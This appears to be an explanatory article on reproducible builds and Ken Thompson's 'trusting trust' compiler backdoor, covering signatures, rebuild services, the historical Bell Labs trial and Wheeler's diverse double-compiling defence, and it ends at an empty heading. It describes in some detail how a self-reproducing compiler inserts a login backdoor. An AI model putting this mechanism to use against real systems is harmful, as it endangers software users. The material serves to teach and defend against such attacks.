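# Reproducible builds and the trusting-trust problem: checking software and AI models against compromised build systems

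## What a rebuild compares and what a match assumes

A reproducible build is a build of a computer program that anyone can repeat with the same result, down to the last bit. Its main use is in security. Most people run programs that someone else compiled, and even when the source code is public, they cannot directly tell whether the file they download came from that code or from a doctored copy. If the build is reproducible, a second party can build the program again and compare the two files. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021) recount in *Reproducible Builds* how a project of the same name set out in 2014 to make all of Debian reproducible. Debian is one of the largest Linux distributions, a complete operating system assembled from thousands of separately maintained packages, and many other systems have since joined the effort. The same doubt arises about AI models, because users also receive a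 model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour, as a finished file from a process they did not see.

### From source code to download

Suppose a programmer writes a small program in C that asks for a password and checks it. Other programmers can read and criticise its source code, but a processor cannot run it. A compiler, which is itself a program, translates the source code into machine instructions, and a linker joins those instructions to the library routines the program needs, such as the one that prints to the screen. The result is a binary, a file that the computer can run but that people can read only with great effort.

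*Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Linux distribution NixOS builds software. A standard script unpacks the source, configures it, compiles it and installs the results in a directory. The script then runs a utility called strip on the finished binaries to remove information they don't need to run, such as symbol names, and adjusts the paths where they look for libraries. The compiler, the linker, strip and the other programs that a build runs make up the toolchain. On Debian's build servers, the last step packs everything into a .deb archive, which is the artifact users install.

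Now give an attacker control of the build machine. The crudest move is to swap the page of C for an altered copy just before the compiler reads it, which is roughly how the SolarWinds intruders, exposed in 2020, planted their backdoor. But the attacker can also leave every copy of the source alone and change the compiler, so that the password check accepts a second password of the attacker's choosing. A tampered library would do as well, since the linker copies or connects its code into the program. So would a tampered strip, which has permission to rewrite each finished binary. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, add the cached dependencies, the environment variables and the upload step to the places where a privileged insider could interfere, and point out that someone with access to the storage server can simply replace the file after the build is over. (Both work for a company that develops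 an alternative to rebuilding, in which special hardware vouches for the build.)

The C source never changes in any of these cases but the crudest, and even there the public copy stays as its reviewers approved it, so more reviewing would not help. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025), in *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing*, give the example of a web browser whose source is clean but which acquires, during compilation, a keylogger that sends passwords to a remote attacker. One could in principle look for the keylogger in the binary, but working back from machine instructions to readable source is not feasible for large programs. The remaining option is to build the binary from the source a second time.

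Build machines are attractive targets because one of them may supply software to a very large number of computers. The Reproducible Builds project also worries that attackers could pressure developers. An attacker has reason to blackmail or threaten a developer who could slip a backdoor into a release unnoticed, but much less reason if outsiders can detect the change.

### What a signature covers

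Publishers usually sign the files they release, but a valid signature does not show that a file was built faithfully from its source. The signer uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a short value from the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the value fits the file, and nobody without the private key can produce a value that does. According to *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin of the US standards agency NIST, a well-implemented signature assures the recipient that the code has not changed since it was signed and that the identified signer controlled it at that time.

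Both assurances cover the file only from the moment it is signed. The backdoor entered the password program earlier, during compilation. The publisher then signs the backdoored binary in good faith, and the signature check succeeds on every user's computer. Cooper and colleagues list the signing of malicious code among the threats to a signing system. A signature guards against a swap on the download server, provided the attacker has not stolen the key, but it doesn't show how the file was built. Build logs, release notes and the "provenance" documents that many build services now produce have much the same weakness. Arko and Asad observe that such records by themselves prove only that some system made a statement. Malka and Engelen (2026), in *Lila*, describe rebuilding as a complement to signing that verifies "what was built, not just who built it".

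### Same source, same environment, same bits

The standard definition, from Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, counts a build as reproducible when anyone who uses the same source, build environment and instructions gets artifacts that match the originals bit for bit. The build environment covers whatever else can affect the output, including the toolchain and libraries with their exact versions, the settings, the operating system, the processor type, and sometimes even the build directory or username. Anyone who claims reproducibility has to specify which of these attributes matter and which files count as artifacts. Artifacts normally include executables and packages but not build logs.

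Let *s* be the source, *e* the environment (including the build instructions), and *B(s, e)* the file the build produces. The build is reproducible if *B(s, e)* has only one value, no matter who runs the build or when. Participants at a summit of the project leaned towards a similar definition, in which only the declared inputs may affect the output, though the notes in Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions* record no final agreement. One complaint was that a build that repeats only in a very peculiar environment meets the definition but is of little use.

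Users care about how software behaves, but requiring identical bits avoids any judgement about which bits matter, and a single changed bit can be enough to open a security hole. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of software for secure hardware enclaves, distinguishes bit-by-bit reproducibility from a looser "semantic" kind, which requires only that two binaries behave identically. Somebody then has to establish that they do. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) compared published packages with their own rebuilds and accepted certain harmless differences in packaging and documentation. They left equivalence of behaviour out of their study because the analysis it needs may be unavailable, incomplete or unsound for an arbitrary package.

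In practice, people compare hashes. A hash function computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from a file of any size. With the common function SHA-256, the hash is always 64 characters long. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and a sound hash function makes it infeasible to construct two different files with the same hash. A rebuilder can therefore publish the hash instead of sending out its copy of the program, and users can compare it with the hash of the file they downloaded.

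When the hashes differ, the meaning depends on whether the build was reproducible to begin with. Suppose the password program prints its compilation date in its version message, which takes a single word of source code in C. A binary compiled on Monday then differs from one compiled on Tuesday, and their hashes differ as completely as they would if one binary contained a backdoor. As long as a program has quirks like this, a mismatch is almost useless as a warning. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi conclude that nobody is justified in trusting software that does not reproduce, because the comparison cannot distinguish harmless causes from malicious ones. Whether or not one accepts that strict conclusion, the problem explains why people who want to catch attackers have spent so much time on timestamps.

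### Recorded and varied environments

Two different exercises are called rebuilding. In one, the rebuilder recreates the original build environment as closely as possible. Debian enables this by writing a .buildinfo file with each build. Lamb and Zacchiroli explain that this file lists the source version, the exact version of every package the build depended on and the hashes of the results. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about the Debian service of that name, Levsen (2026) describes how the service uses these files to repeat the builds and compares the output with what Debian distributes.

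The other exercise changes the environment on purpose. An older Debian service builds each package twice, under conditions that its operators make as different as they can. When Lamb and Zacchiroli wrote, the service made more than thirty changes for the second build, including setting the clock 18 months ahead, changing the hostname, language and kernel, and reversing the order in which the file system listed its files. If the output depends on any of these conditions, the two builds differ, and a developer can look for the cause.

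The varied test compares two test builds with each other. It shows how robust the build is, but a package could pass it while the copy on the download server contained a backdoor. The test against the recorded environment examines the published file. A package may pass that test and fail under variation, for instance if it stores the name of its build directory and the rebuilder uses the same directory. *Source packages*, a chapter of Debian's policy manual, asks for identical packages when the path, the environment variables, the processor architecture and the versions of the dependencies are all fixed. It also recommends a stricter standard under which the path and most of the variables may change. Lamb and Zacchiroli's definition is stricter still, requiring the same result "no matter the environment" once the source and the build dependencies are fixed.

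Neither exercise normally changes the compiler. Reproducible Builds' *Adding build variance* lists the toolchain and the declared dependencies among the things a project may hold constant. This makes sense because two versions of an honest compiler can translate the same source into different instructions. But if the declared toolchain includes a tampered compiler, every rebuild will use it, even when testers vary the clock and hostname.

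In practice, a rebuild also requires that somebody recorded the original build environment. Debian builds its packages centrally and keeps these records. On npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, maintainers build the files on their own machines or on outside services and upload them finished, so the registry has no authoritative record of how each file was built. Solarin and colleagues therefore distinguish reproducible from *verifiable*. An artifact is verifiable if an outsider who starts with only the published file can recover enough about its source and environment to produce an equivalent copy. Even a deterministic build isn't verifiable if nobody can find out which revision of the source went into it.

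### From a match to a safe file

If the hashes agree, the published file equals *B(s, e)*, the output of this source and this environment. The match rules out tampering that affected only the publisher's build machine and was not part of the recorded environment, because the publisher's file would then have differed from the rebuilder's. But as Malka and colleagues stress, reproducing a binary confirms that the build is deterministic and leaves open whether its environment can be trusted. Calling the file safe requires four further conditions. Most of the evidence about reproducible builds, including constructed attacks, a formal proof, mass rebuilds and reports of real break-ins, bears on whether those conditions hold.

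1. The source is honest. If the programmer wrote a secret second password into the page of C, every rebuild will contain it, and all the hashes will agree. Ordinary security holes survive in the same way. Levsen says plainly that insecure software remains insecure when someone builds it reproducibly. The source of the libraries a program uses matters as much as its own.

2. The build environment is honest. The rebuilder copies *e*, and whatever is wrong with *e* comes along in the copy. The environment consists of binaries too, each of which somebody built with earlier binaries, so one cannot settle the question by reading source code. A compiler can even carry a backdoor that it reproduces in its own successors. Lamb and Zacchiroli call this a recursive question, and rebuilding one package at a time does not answer it.

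3. The rebuilder is independent of the attacker. Otherwise the report of a match may be false. This is a separate matter from the second condition, because a perfectly independent rebuilder can still install a tampered compiler in good faith. Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that many builders could announce their hashes and that users might trust the one that more than half of them report, so that an attacker would have to take over at least half the builders. That arithmetic works only if the builders do not all fall together. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions*, from an industry framework for supply-chain security, describe a case in which they would: every rebuilder runs the same pipeline software, and that software has a flaw which an attacker can trigger by sending in a build request. Levsen, who has worked on Debian's reproducibility since 2014, appeals for more people to run rebuilders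 by asking the audience, "do you really want to put all your trust in me?"

4. The user receives the file that the rebuilder checked. A publisher, or someone who has broken into the publisher's servers, could offer the clean file to the rebuilders and a different one to a single chosen victim. The match would be genuine and the victim would still have the backdoor. The remedy is for the user's own computer to compare hashes before it runs the file, and to have some assurance that the hash it compares against is the one everybody else sees. A transparency log, a public record of hashes to which entries can be added but from which none can be removed, would give that assurance. In May 2026 Levsen still listed the use of such logs to compare rebuild results as future work.

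## Thompson's compiler: an attack that leaves no trace in source code

The idea of a compiler that passes a backdoor on to later versions of itself goes back at least to a US Air Force evaluation of Multics, a multi-user operating system. *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (Karger and Schell, 1974) discussed "trap doors", hidden changes that let an intruder back into a system. Source review can't find a trap door placed only in the binary, but recompiling from the unmodified source removes it.

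Karger and Schell proposed the compiler trap door as a way for an intruder to keep access even after a complete recompilation of the system. Most of the privileged core of Multics was written in the programming language PL/1. The intruder would alter the PL/1 compiler to detect when it was compiling part of that core, add a trap door to the machine code, and leave the addition out of the printed listing. Because the compiler was also written in PL/1, the alteration could preserve itself when somebody recompiled the compiler. They add in a footnote that the attack does not require a high-level language, and that an assembler, which turns symbolic machine instructions into binary ones, could carry the same kind of trap door.

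They thought the attack was practical. Because it requires detailed knowledge of the compiler, they estimated that it would cost perhaps five times as much as the simpler attacks they had priced at under $4,000. They added that a foreign agent would consider even sums several hundred times larger minor. They also described a variant in which the intruder changes the startup code so that it reinstalls the trap doors every time the system starts. Such a change is hard to find because few people understand that code well.

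The report covers all this very briefly. Multicians, a website on the history of Multics, describes the compiler passage as "a few lines", and those lines leave open how a compiler would insert its own hidden code into the next compiler. Still, in *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) rated the demonstration that malicious software could subvert the system's protections as considerably more important than any single flaw they had found.

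### Three steps to a hidden backdoor

Ken Thompson, who developed the Unix operating system at Bell Labs with Dennis Ritchie, made the idea famous in October 1983, when he explained in his Turing Award lecture how he had built such a compiler. In the printed version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), he credited an Air Force critique of Multics that he could no longer trace and listed as "Unknown Air Force Document". He built up to the attack with two harmless exercises.

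The first is to write a program that prints its own source code. At first sight this looks impossible, since a program that prints a text has to contain the text, and the copy inside it would need a further copy inside that. The way out is to store the text once, as data, and use it twice. A one-line program in the language Python does it:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The first half stores a template under the name s. The second half prints the template, filling the gap marked %r with the template itself in quotation marks and turning the doubled percent sign into a single one. The output is exactly the line above. Thompson's example in C is longer but works the same way, with the stored text as a list of character codes that the program prints once as numbers and once as letters. The next steps of his argument rely on two properties of such programs: another program can easily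 write one, and it can carry any amount of extra text, which it copies along with everything else.

The second exercise shows that a compiler binary can hold information that its source code lacks. In C, programmers write "\n" for the character that starts a new line. The compiler has to replace those two symbols with a number, but the source of the C compiler, also written in C, need not contain that number. It can define a backslash followed by n as '\n'. This definition is circular, and it works only because the binary that translates the source already contains the number.

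Thompson gives the example of adding a new symbol, "\v" for a vertical tab, to the compiler. The existing compiler rejects the circular definition because "\v" is not yet legal C. The programmer therefore writes the code for a vertical tab, 11, into the source, compiles it and installs the result as the official compiler. Now "\v" is legal, and the programmer can replace the 11 with the circular definition. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, and every new compiler binary gets it from the previous one. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen. The source code of a compiler that compiles itself is therefore not a complete description of the binary, even when everybody is honest.

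The attack combines the two exercises. Thompson first changed the compiler's source so that it would miscompile login, the Unix program that checks passwords, when it found a certain pattern in login's source. The resulting login would accept either the user's real password or a fixed one that Thompson knew. Anyone who glanced at the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second pattern, which matched the compiler itself. When the compiler found that pattern, it substituted a self-reproducing program that put both changes back. He compiled the modified source once, installed the binary and deleted both changes from the source. Thompson illustrates the attack with a few lines of schematic code that use placeholders for the patterns and the "bugs".

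### The real code

Almost forty years later, Thompson mentioned at a Linux conference that he still had the program and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, one of the developers of the Go programming language, saw the recording and asked. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) includes the code, a commentary and an online emulator of the old Unix in which anyone can repeat the attack. The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. The files date from June 1975, and the code can be at most about a year older, because it does not work on the version of Unix released in June 1974.

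The attack takes place in the preprocessor, the first stage of the C compiler, which reads the source line by line. After reading each line, the tampered compiler runs a function called codenih ("nih" stands for "not invented here"). The function skips any tabs at the start of the line and compares what follows, letter by letter, with four fixed pieces of text.

| Text that codenih matches | Where it occurs | What codenih does |
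|---|---|---|
| `namep = crypt(pwbuf);` | the source of login | adds code that accepts the password "codenih" |
| `av[4] = "-P";` | the compiler's source | adds nothing, sets a counter to 1 |
| `while(getline()) {` | the compiler's source, if the counter is 1 | adds a call to codenih, sets the counter to 2 |
| `fflush(obuf);` | the compiler's source, if the counter is 2 | adds a call to a second function, repronih, sets the counter to 3 |

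The line from login encrypts the typed password so that login can compare it with the stored one. If the user has typed "codenih", the added code moves the two pointers used for the comparison to the ends of their strings, so the check succeeds. The counter is needed because a line like `while(getline()) {` could occur in many programs, so a file counts as the compiler only if the much more unusual first line has already appeared in it.

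Once the counter reaches 3, repronih appends all of Thompson's code to the compiler's source as it passes through. It prints a stored list of numbers twice, once as numbers and once as text, as in the first exercise. The 20-line script prepares the list for the first compilation. C programmers can ask the compiler to print the preprocessor's output, which would have shown the added lines, so Thompson made codenih do nothing in that case.

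The compiler therefore does all the tampering on text in memory, after it reads the source file and before it translates it, so the file on disk never changes. Cox reports that he at first could not believe how small the change was. He had always imagined something more elaborate, with pattern matching deep inside the compiler. He found that the code contains nothing surprising for someone who knows how to make a program print itself, although Ritchie had written of the "considerable labor" of producing a working example.

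Cox starts with a clean compiler and two versions of the compiler's source, the original and a copy with Thompson's changes. The clean compiler turns the original into a binary of 10,724 bytes and the modified copy into one of 12,918 bytes. Cox then compiles the original source with the tampered compiler, and the result is again 12,918 bytes. It differs from the tampered compiler in six bytes, because each binary contains the name of its source file and the names differ. When this new compiler compiles the original source, it produces an identical copy of itself. Cox installs this compiler, rebuilds the compiler and then login from clean source, and logs in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih".

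Anyone with a clean binary to compare would easily notice the extra 2,194 bytes, about a fifth of the clean binary's size. But someone who has only the tampered compiler and the clean source gets the same 12,918 bytes every time they recompile, and so does anyone else who rebuilds with that compiler.

The attack also works on modern compilers. Cox wrote a version for the present-day Go compiler that places a small piece of code between the source file and the part of the compiler that reads it. If the file contains a main program with the greeting "hello, world", the code changes the greeting to "backdoored!". If the file is the one in the Go compiler that reads source code, the code inserts itself again. Cox installed the altered compiler, discarded the changes to its source, and used it to rebuild the compiler from the clean source. A hello-world program compiled with the result printed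 "backdoored!". In a thesis at the University of Oslo, Skrimstad also built a self-replicating attack on the Go compiler that survives compilation from clean source.

According to Cox, the Go project addresses this problem by never requiring its compiler to compile itself. Each release builds with an earlier one, going back to Go 1.4, whose compiler is written in C. Anyone can build the releases in order from Go 1.4 without using someone else's Go binary, though they still have to obtain a C compiler from elsewhere.

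### Why small changes to the source can break it

A few weeks before the lecture, people on a Unix mailing list were discussing a rumour of such a compiler. Muuss (1983), in *Need trojan horse info*, thought the rumour was a clever ruse to warn people of what could happen. One reason was that sites often changed login to suit themselves and occasionally changed the preprocessor, which would probably defeat whatever method the attack used to find the right place.

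The published code supports Muuss's technical point, though he was wrong about the ruse. The compiler recognizes login by looking for 21 characters in an exact order. If a programmer renames the variable `namep`, or removes the space before the equals sign, the compiler produces a login without the backdoor. A change to either of the first two lines it matches in the compiler's own source is worse for the attacker, because codenih then adds nothing, the next compiler is clean, and installing it ends the attack. If the third line changes instead, codenih still inserts a call to itself, but repronih never supplies that function. The build would then stop with an error about a missing function called codenih, which no one at the site had written.

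In the June 1974 version of Unix, the preprocessor acted only on files that began with "#", and the compiler's own source did not. Cox explains that Thompson's code therefore could not have copied itself in that version, although nobody had intended this behaviour as a defence.

A defender can't rely on this, because they don't know which lines the attacker has chosen and can only hope to change one of them by accident. An attacker can pick lines that have stayed the same for years, or match something more general than exact text, though this takes more code and increases the risk of altering the wrong program. An attacker who still has access can also install a new version when the source changes. Without such maintenance, the backdoor depends on the future text of a program that other people are free to edit. A backdoor that lasts for some months, or until the next major rewrite, is therefore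 much more plausible than one that has been in every C compiler since 1975. However, a login binary that the tampered compiler has already produced stays backdoored until someone recompiles it.

### The trial at Bell Labs

Thompson built the compiler, let another group at Bell Labs take it, and waited to see whether they would find out. The earliest written account is Ritchie's message *Joy of reproduction* (1982), written a year before the lecture. It says that "we" installed the tampered preprocessor on another system at the Labs, where it lasted for several months, until someone happened to copy in the binary from a different machine.

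The group was the Programmer's Workbench (PWB), which was adapting Unix for large numbers of programmers. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks names the Unix Support Group instead, in its entry *"Unix Support Group" event*, but Cox compared the many tellings of the story and concluded that this is a mistake.

John Mashey, who worked on PWB, explained how the compiler reached PWB in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Mashey* (2018). There were no packaged releases, so people drove to Thompson's building, logged in to his machine and copied whatever was new. Ritchie was adding features to C and rewriting parts of the compiler to use them, so a group's old compiler could not compile the new source. The group had to copy the new binary too. The attack therefore spread through the legitimate practice described in Thompson's second exercise.

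A bug in Thompson's backdoor led to its discovery by making the compiler's build non-reproducible. In a 2021 message that Linderman (2021) quotes in full in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, Thompson recalls that the PWB group recompiled the compiler and found it one byte larger, then recompiled it and found it larger again. The backdoor's stored text gained a zero byte each time it was copied. Cox notes that binaries on that system always had an even number of bytes, so the file must have grown by two bytes every second time. The version that Cox ran does not have the bug, so the same check would not have detected the backdoor.

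Linderman remembers a second clue. A colleague, Larry Wehr, ran nm, a utility that lists the names in a binary, and saw a function that was not in the source. Mashey also mentions a function name that was in the binary but not in the source, and thinks an officemate noticed it. This was also lucky, since an attacker could have removed the names with strip or, as Linderman suggests, avoided them by not dividing the code into functions so neatly.

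The witnesses disagree on whether the group ever understood what it had found. Thompson wrote in his message that the group played with the compiler until the self-copying part broke, and that he doubted they realised what was going on. At the 2023 conference he said flatly that they had not found out. Mashey says that he logged in to Thompson's machine and found the code there, and he believes PWB was the only group to do so. Ritchie wrote his message some seven years after the events, and the other accounts are memories from more than forty years after. The witnesses agree that the trial took place, that it involved one group, and that it ended with a clean compiler.

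The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, says its editor heard two reports that the tampered login reached BBN, a research company outside Bell Labs, and that someone used it to log in there as "kt". Cox asked Thompson about this, and Thompson replied that it could not have got to BBN. The story also doesn't fit the code, which provides a secret password for existing accounts but no special login name. Cox therefore calls the story false. Ritchie promised in 1982 that no distributed version of Unix had ever contained the backdoor, though he admitted to "considerable temptation" because the National Security Agency was then acquiring the system. Norman Wilson (2000) writes in *Viral Unix Compiler* that he heard from insiders that no such system ever left Bell Labs. *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler* (Kepe, 2025) reprints a 2011 email in which Thompson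 says it was built "and not distributed". Most of this evidence comes from the people responsible and their colleagues, but the only evidence against it is two anonymous second-hand reports, with a detail that the code contradicts.

Thompson's source code became public without causing harm. Ritchie gave a set of old tapes to a Unix historian in 1997, and Thompson's file was on one of them. The historian put the whole set online in July 2023, two months before Cox wrote to Thompson, and nobody noticed the file.

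### Thompson's moral

Thompson ended the lecture with a moral: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that no amount of checking source code would protect anyone from untrusted code. He said he could have used an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode instead of the compiler, and that the lower the level, the harder such a bug would be to find.

Thompson's working compiler shows that a binary can contain a backdoor that is absent from all the source code, including the compiler's own, and that rebuilding everything from that source does not remove it. Cox's emulator lets anyone confirm this in a few minutes. This single example is enough to refute the general claim that people who have read all of a program's source know what the program does. As Cox points out, the Air Force report had recommended that buyers require source code so that they could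 inspect a system on delivery. The report had also named the compiler trap door as an obstacle to such inspection.

Thompson extended the argument to assemblers, loaders and microcode by analogy, but he reported no experiments on them. Researchers have since carried out the same attack through a build tool that is not a compiler, which supports the analogy. The lecture does not show that the attack is undetectable. The group on which he tried it noticed something was wrong from the size of the binary and the names inside it. Later retellings exaggerated the attack. In the version repeated by Schneier (2006) in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, the compiler had also rigged the disassembler, the tool for inspecting machine code, so that people who examined the binaries saw nothing wrong. Thompson's published code targets only login and the compiler. As late as 2006, Schneier wrote that "everyone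 knows that there's no defense".

The moral is hard to follow. If the PWB programmers had distrusted Bell Labs' login and written their own, the compiler would have put the backdoor into that program too, provided it happened to include the line that encrypts the password in the same form. Writing a program oneself therefore gives no protection unless one has also written the compiler, the assembler and the loader, and designed the processor. Nobody has done that for a computer in ordinary use, so taken literally the moral means that nobody should trust anything. The line printed under the lecture's title is milder and suggests that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. But the backdoor reached the PWB programmers because they trusted the man who wrote their compiler, whom they knew well.

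The moral also leaves out evidence that could come from neither reading the source nor knowing the author. Muuss ended his 1983 message with a quiz that asked other readers to design tests proving that the preprocessor did *not* contain the sabotage. Ordinary testing can't prove this, since the tampered compiler behaves normally on every program except two. Wheeler (2009) worked out an answer in a doctoral dissertation, which is to rebuild the suspect compiler using a second, independent one and compare the results.

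## Diverse double-compiling: the proof and the tests on real compilers

Many compilers can compile their own source code, and developers have long tested them by letting the compiler build itself several times and checking that the result stops changing. This finds many accidental errors, but it doesn't answer Muuss's quiz, because a compiler like Thompson's passes. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, adds a second compiler of different origin, which makes the attack much harder to hide.

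### Why the self-compilation test misses the attack

Let *c(s, b)* stand for the binary that results when the compiler binary *b* compiles the source *s*. The tester starts with some existing compiler *m* that can handle *s* and compiles three times:

- *m0 = c(s, m)*
- *m1 = c(s, m0)*
- *m2 = c(s, m1)*

The files *m0* and *m1* usually differ, because *m* and *m0* generate different machine instructions for the same source. But *m0* and *m1* are both translations of *s*, so they should behave the same way, and the files they produce when compiling *s*, *m1* and *m2*, should be identical. The tester therefore checks whether *m1* equals *m2*. GCC, the standard C compiler on Linux, includes this check in its build process.

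A difference reveals an error of some kind, but a match shows only that the compiler reproduces itself. A tampered compiler can do that too, as Thompson's did when Cox ran it. The equation *c(s, x) = x* therefore has at least two solutions for the same source, the clean compiler and the tampered one, and recompiling never turns one into the other.

The self-compilation test catches careless attackers, and it would have exposed the bug that gave Thompson's compiler away at Bell Labs. Wheeler's dissertation had stated that nobody ever detected the attack. Wheeler corrected this in *Dissertation Errata for “Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling”* (2019) and added that a better-resourced attacker could have found the bug by checking the work more thoroughly. The self-compilation test is a convenient way for an attacker to do that checking.

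Its weakness is that everything descends from one starting compiler. As Wheeler points out, the test never compares the results from two different ones.

### Two compilations and a comparison

Henry Spencer sketched a test that does this in a short posting in 1998. According to Wheeler's FAQ page on the method, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, Spencer never pursued the idea and eventually forgot about it. Earlier authors had suggested compiling a suspect compiler's source with a different compiler to remove a backdoor, but they hadn't noticed that the result could match the original binary exactly. An exact match makes the test practical because any computer can check whether two files are identical, whereas no general procedure can decide whether two different binaries behave alike. Outsiders can also run the test after a compiler's release, so not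 every user has to rebuild the compiler.

Wheeler named the method diverse double-compiling (DDC) and presented it at a security conference in 2005, at first only for compilers that compile themselves. The dissertation extends it to compilers that a different compiler has built. It uses the following names:

- *c_A* is the binary under test, and *s_A* is the source from which it supposedly came.
- *c_P* is the parent, the compiler that supposedly produced *c_A*, and *s_P* is the parent's source.
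- *c_T* is the trusted compiler, which has to be able to compile *s_P* and should have as little as possible in common with the others.

The test has three steps:

1. Compile the parent's source with the trusted compiler: *stage 1 = c(s_P, c_T)*.
2. Compile the source under test with the result: *stage 2 = c(s_A, stage 1)*.
3. Compare stage 2 with *c_A*, bit for bit.

The suspect binary never has to run during these steps. The parent is often an older version of the same compiler. If the compiler built itself, *s_P* and *s_A* are the same, and the tester compiles one source twice.

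Wheeler recommends first repeating the original build with *c_P* to see whether it produces *c_A*. This "regeneration check" gives no assurance against the attack, because a tampered compiler also passes it. It serves as a control that can reveal, before DDC is run, that the tester does not know some setting or library version from the original build. That alone would make DDC fail.

Calling *c_T* "trusted" means only that the tester has good reason to believe it contains nothing that would alter the result when it compiles *s_P*. It may otherwise be slow, full of bugs, or even malicious towards other programs.

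### A clean case and a tampered case

Thompson's compiler, with the file sizes that Cox published, can serve as an example. The same clean source *s* belonged to the clean binary and the tampered one. Suppose that a suspicious user had also owned a C compiler by some other author that could compile *s*. Thompson's compiler compiles itself, so *s_P* and *s_A* are both *s*. The test would have gone like this:

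| Step | If the user has the clean compiler | If the user has the tampered compiler |
|---|---|---|
| File under test, *c_A* | 10,724 bytes | 12,918 bytes |
| Stage 1: *c_T* compiles *s* | a working compiler of some other size | the same file as in the clean case |
| Stage 2: stage 1 compiles *s* | 10,724 bytes | 10,724 bytes |
| Comparison of stage 2 with *c_A* | identical | different |

In the clean case, the other author's compiler translates *s* in its own way. It may use other instructions or arrange them in another order, so stage 1 looks quite unlike *c_A*, and comparing those two files would tell the user nothing. But stage 1 does what *s* prescribes. When the user gives it *s* to compile, it picks the same instructions, in the same order, as the clean compiler would. Stage 2 is therefore the clean compiler, down to the last bit. (The user would have to keep the original name of the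 source file, since Thompson's compiler stores that name in the binary.)

If the suspect file has been tampered with, the first two compilations are the same as in the untampered case, because they don't involve that file. The other author's compiler does not contain Thompson's code, so neither stage 1 nor stage 2 contains it. The suspect file still has the added code, so it differs from stage 2 and the comparison fails.

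### Why different compilers lead to the same file

On the web page, Wheeler complains that people keep mistakenly thinking DDC requires two different compilers to produce the same machine code. Different compilers almost never do, and it even helps if *c_T* generates code for a different type of processor.

The dissertation explains the point with a C program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two C compilers will turn it into two different binaries, but both binaries must print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is a binary. Stage 1 and the parent *c_P* are different translations of the same source *s_P*, so they must give the same output if they receive the same input, *s_A*.

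This is also why the method needs two compilations. A compiler's source determines what kind of machine code it produces, but its own machine code depends on the compiler that translated it. After the first compilation, the result is still machine code generated by *c_T*. Only the second compilation produces the kind of code that *s_P* prescribes, which can be compared with *c_A*.

The two translations have to agree only where the language defines the result. Wheeler's second example program reads a number and adds one. Given the input 5, it must print 6 whichever C compiler built it. Given 2,147,483,648, the results may differ, because the C standard guarantees only that an ordinary integer variable can hold 16-bit numbers. A compiler whose source relies on something the standard leaves open may therefore fail the test even if nobody has tampered with it. Avoiding such constructs, or choosing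 a *c_T* that treats them as the source expects, prevents this.

### The theorems and their assumptions

The proofs use two relations. A compiler *accurately translates* a source if it implements the language correctly when compiling that source. A binary *exactly corresponds* to a source if it does nothing more, nothing less and nothing different from what the source specifies. The central theorem is:

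*If stage 2 = c_A, then c_A exactly corresponds to s_A.*

Apart from definitions, the theorem assumes that *c_T* accurately translates *s_P*, and that *s_P*, once accurately translated, yields a compiler that accurately translates *s_A*. It follows that stage 1, which *c_T* made from *s_P*, accurately translates *s_A*. Stage 2, which stage 1 made from *s_A*, therefore exactly corresponds to *s_A*. If *c_A* is identical to stage 2, it corresponds to *s_A* too. The argument does not depend on where *c_A* came from, so it holds even if an attacker supplied *c_A*.

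This would be of little use if honest compilers rarely matched. Wheeler therefore also proved that stage 2 and *c_A* are always equal under the following conditions:

- *c_T* accurately translates *s_P*.
- *c_P* exactly corresponds to *s_P*.
- *c_A* really is the result of compiling *s_A* with *c_P*.
- The compiler that *s_P* describes is deterministic and portable when it compiles *s_A*.

A deterministic compiler always gives the same output for the same input. Its output must not depend on the clock, random numbers, memory addresses or the order in which its threads run. A compiler may use random numbers internally if the tester can fix the seed, as GCC allows. A portable compiler also gives the same output on all the systems involved.

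Only the parent compiler has to meet this last condition. The trusted compiler could produce a different stage 1 each time, because stage 1 only has to work correctly and is never compared with anything. The central theorem doesn't require determinism, because its conclusion follows if the files match. Determinism matters for interpreting a mismatch.

A third theorem covers the common case in which a still older compiler produced *c_P*. If that compiler accurately translated *s_P*, then *c_P* exactly corresponds to *s_P*. The tester can therefore check the older compiler's work instead of assuming the correspondence.

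The converse of the central theorem is false. If somebody added unused bytes to the end of an uncompromised compiler, it would still do exactly what its source specifies but would no longer equal stage 2.

Wheeler first wrote the proofs by hand and found them very difficult to check and amend. He then used the program prover9 to generate the final versions and a separate program, ivy, to verify each step. He also used mace4 to show that the assumptions do not contradict one another, which matters because anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions. In a blog post, Wheeler (2009) explained that he made this effort because the attack had a reputation as "uncounterable" and he wanted to show that the existence of a countermeasure was more than his opinion.

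There is little reason to doubt the logic, which a reader can follow without any of these programs. The assumption that *c_T* accurately translates *s_P* is harder to justify, since it requires that *c_T* have no matching backdoor. The theorem turns a question about a suspect compiler into a question about how another compiler handles one particular source. This helps because the tester can choose the other compiler and repeat the test with several, but no formal proof can show whether the choice was good.

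### What a mismatch can mean

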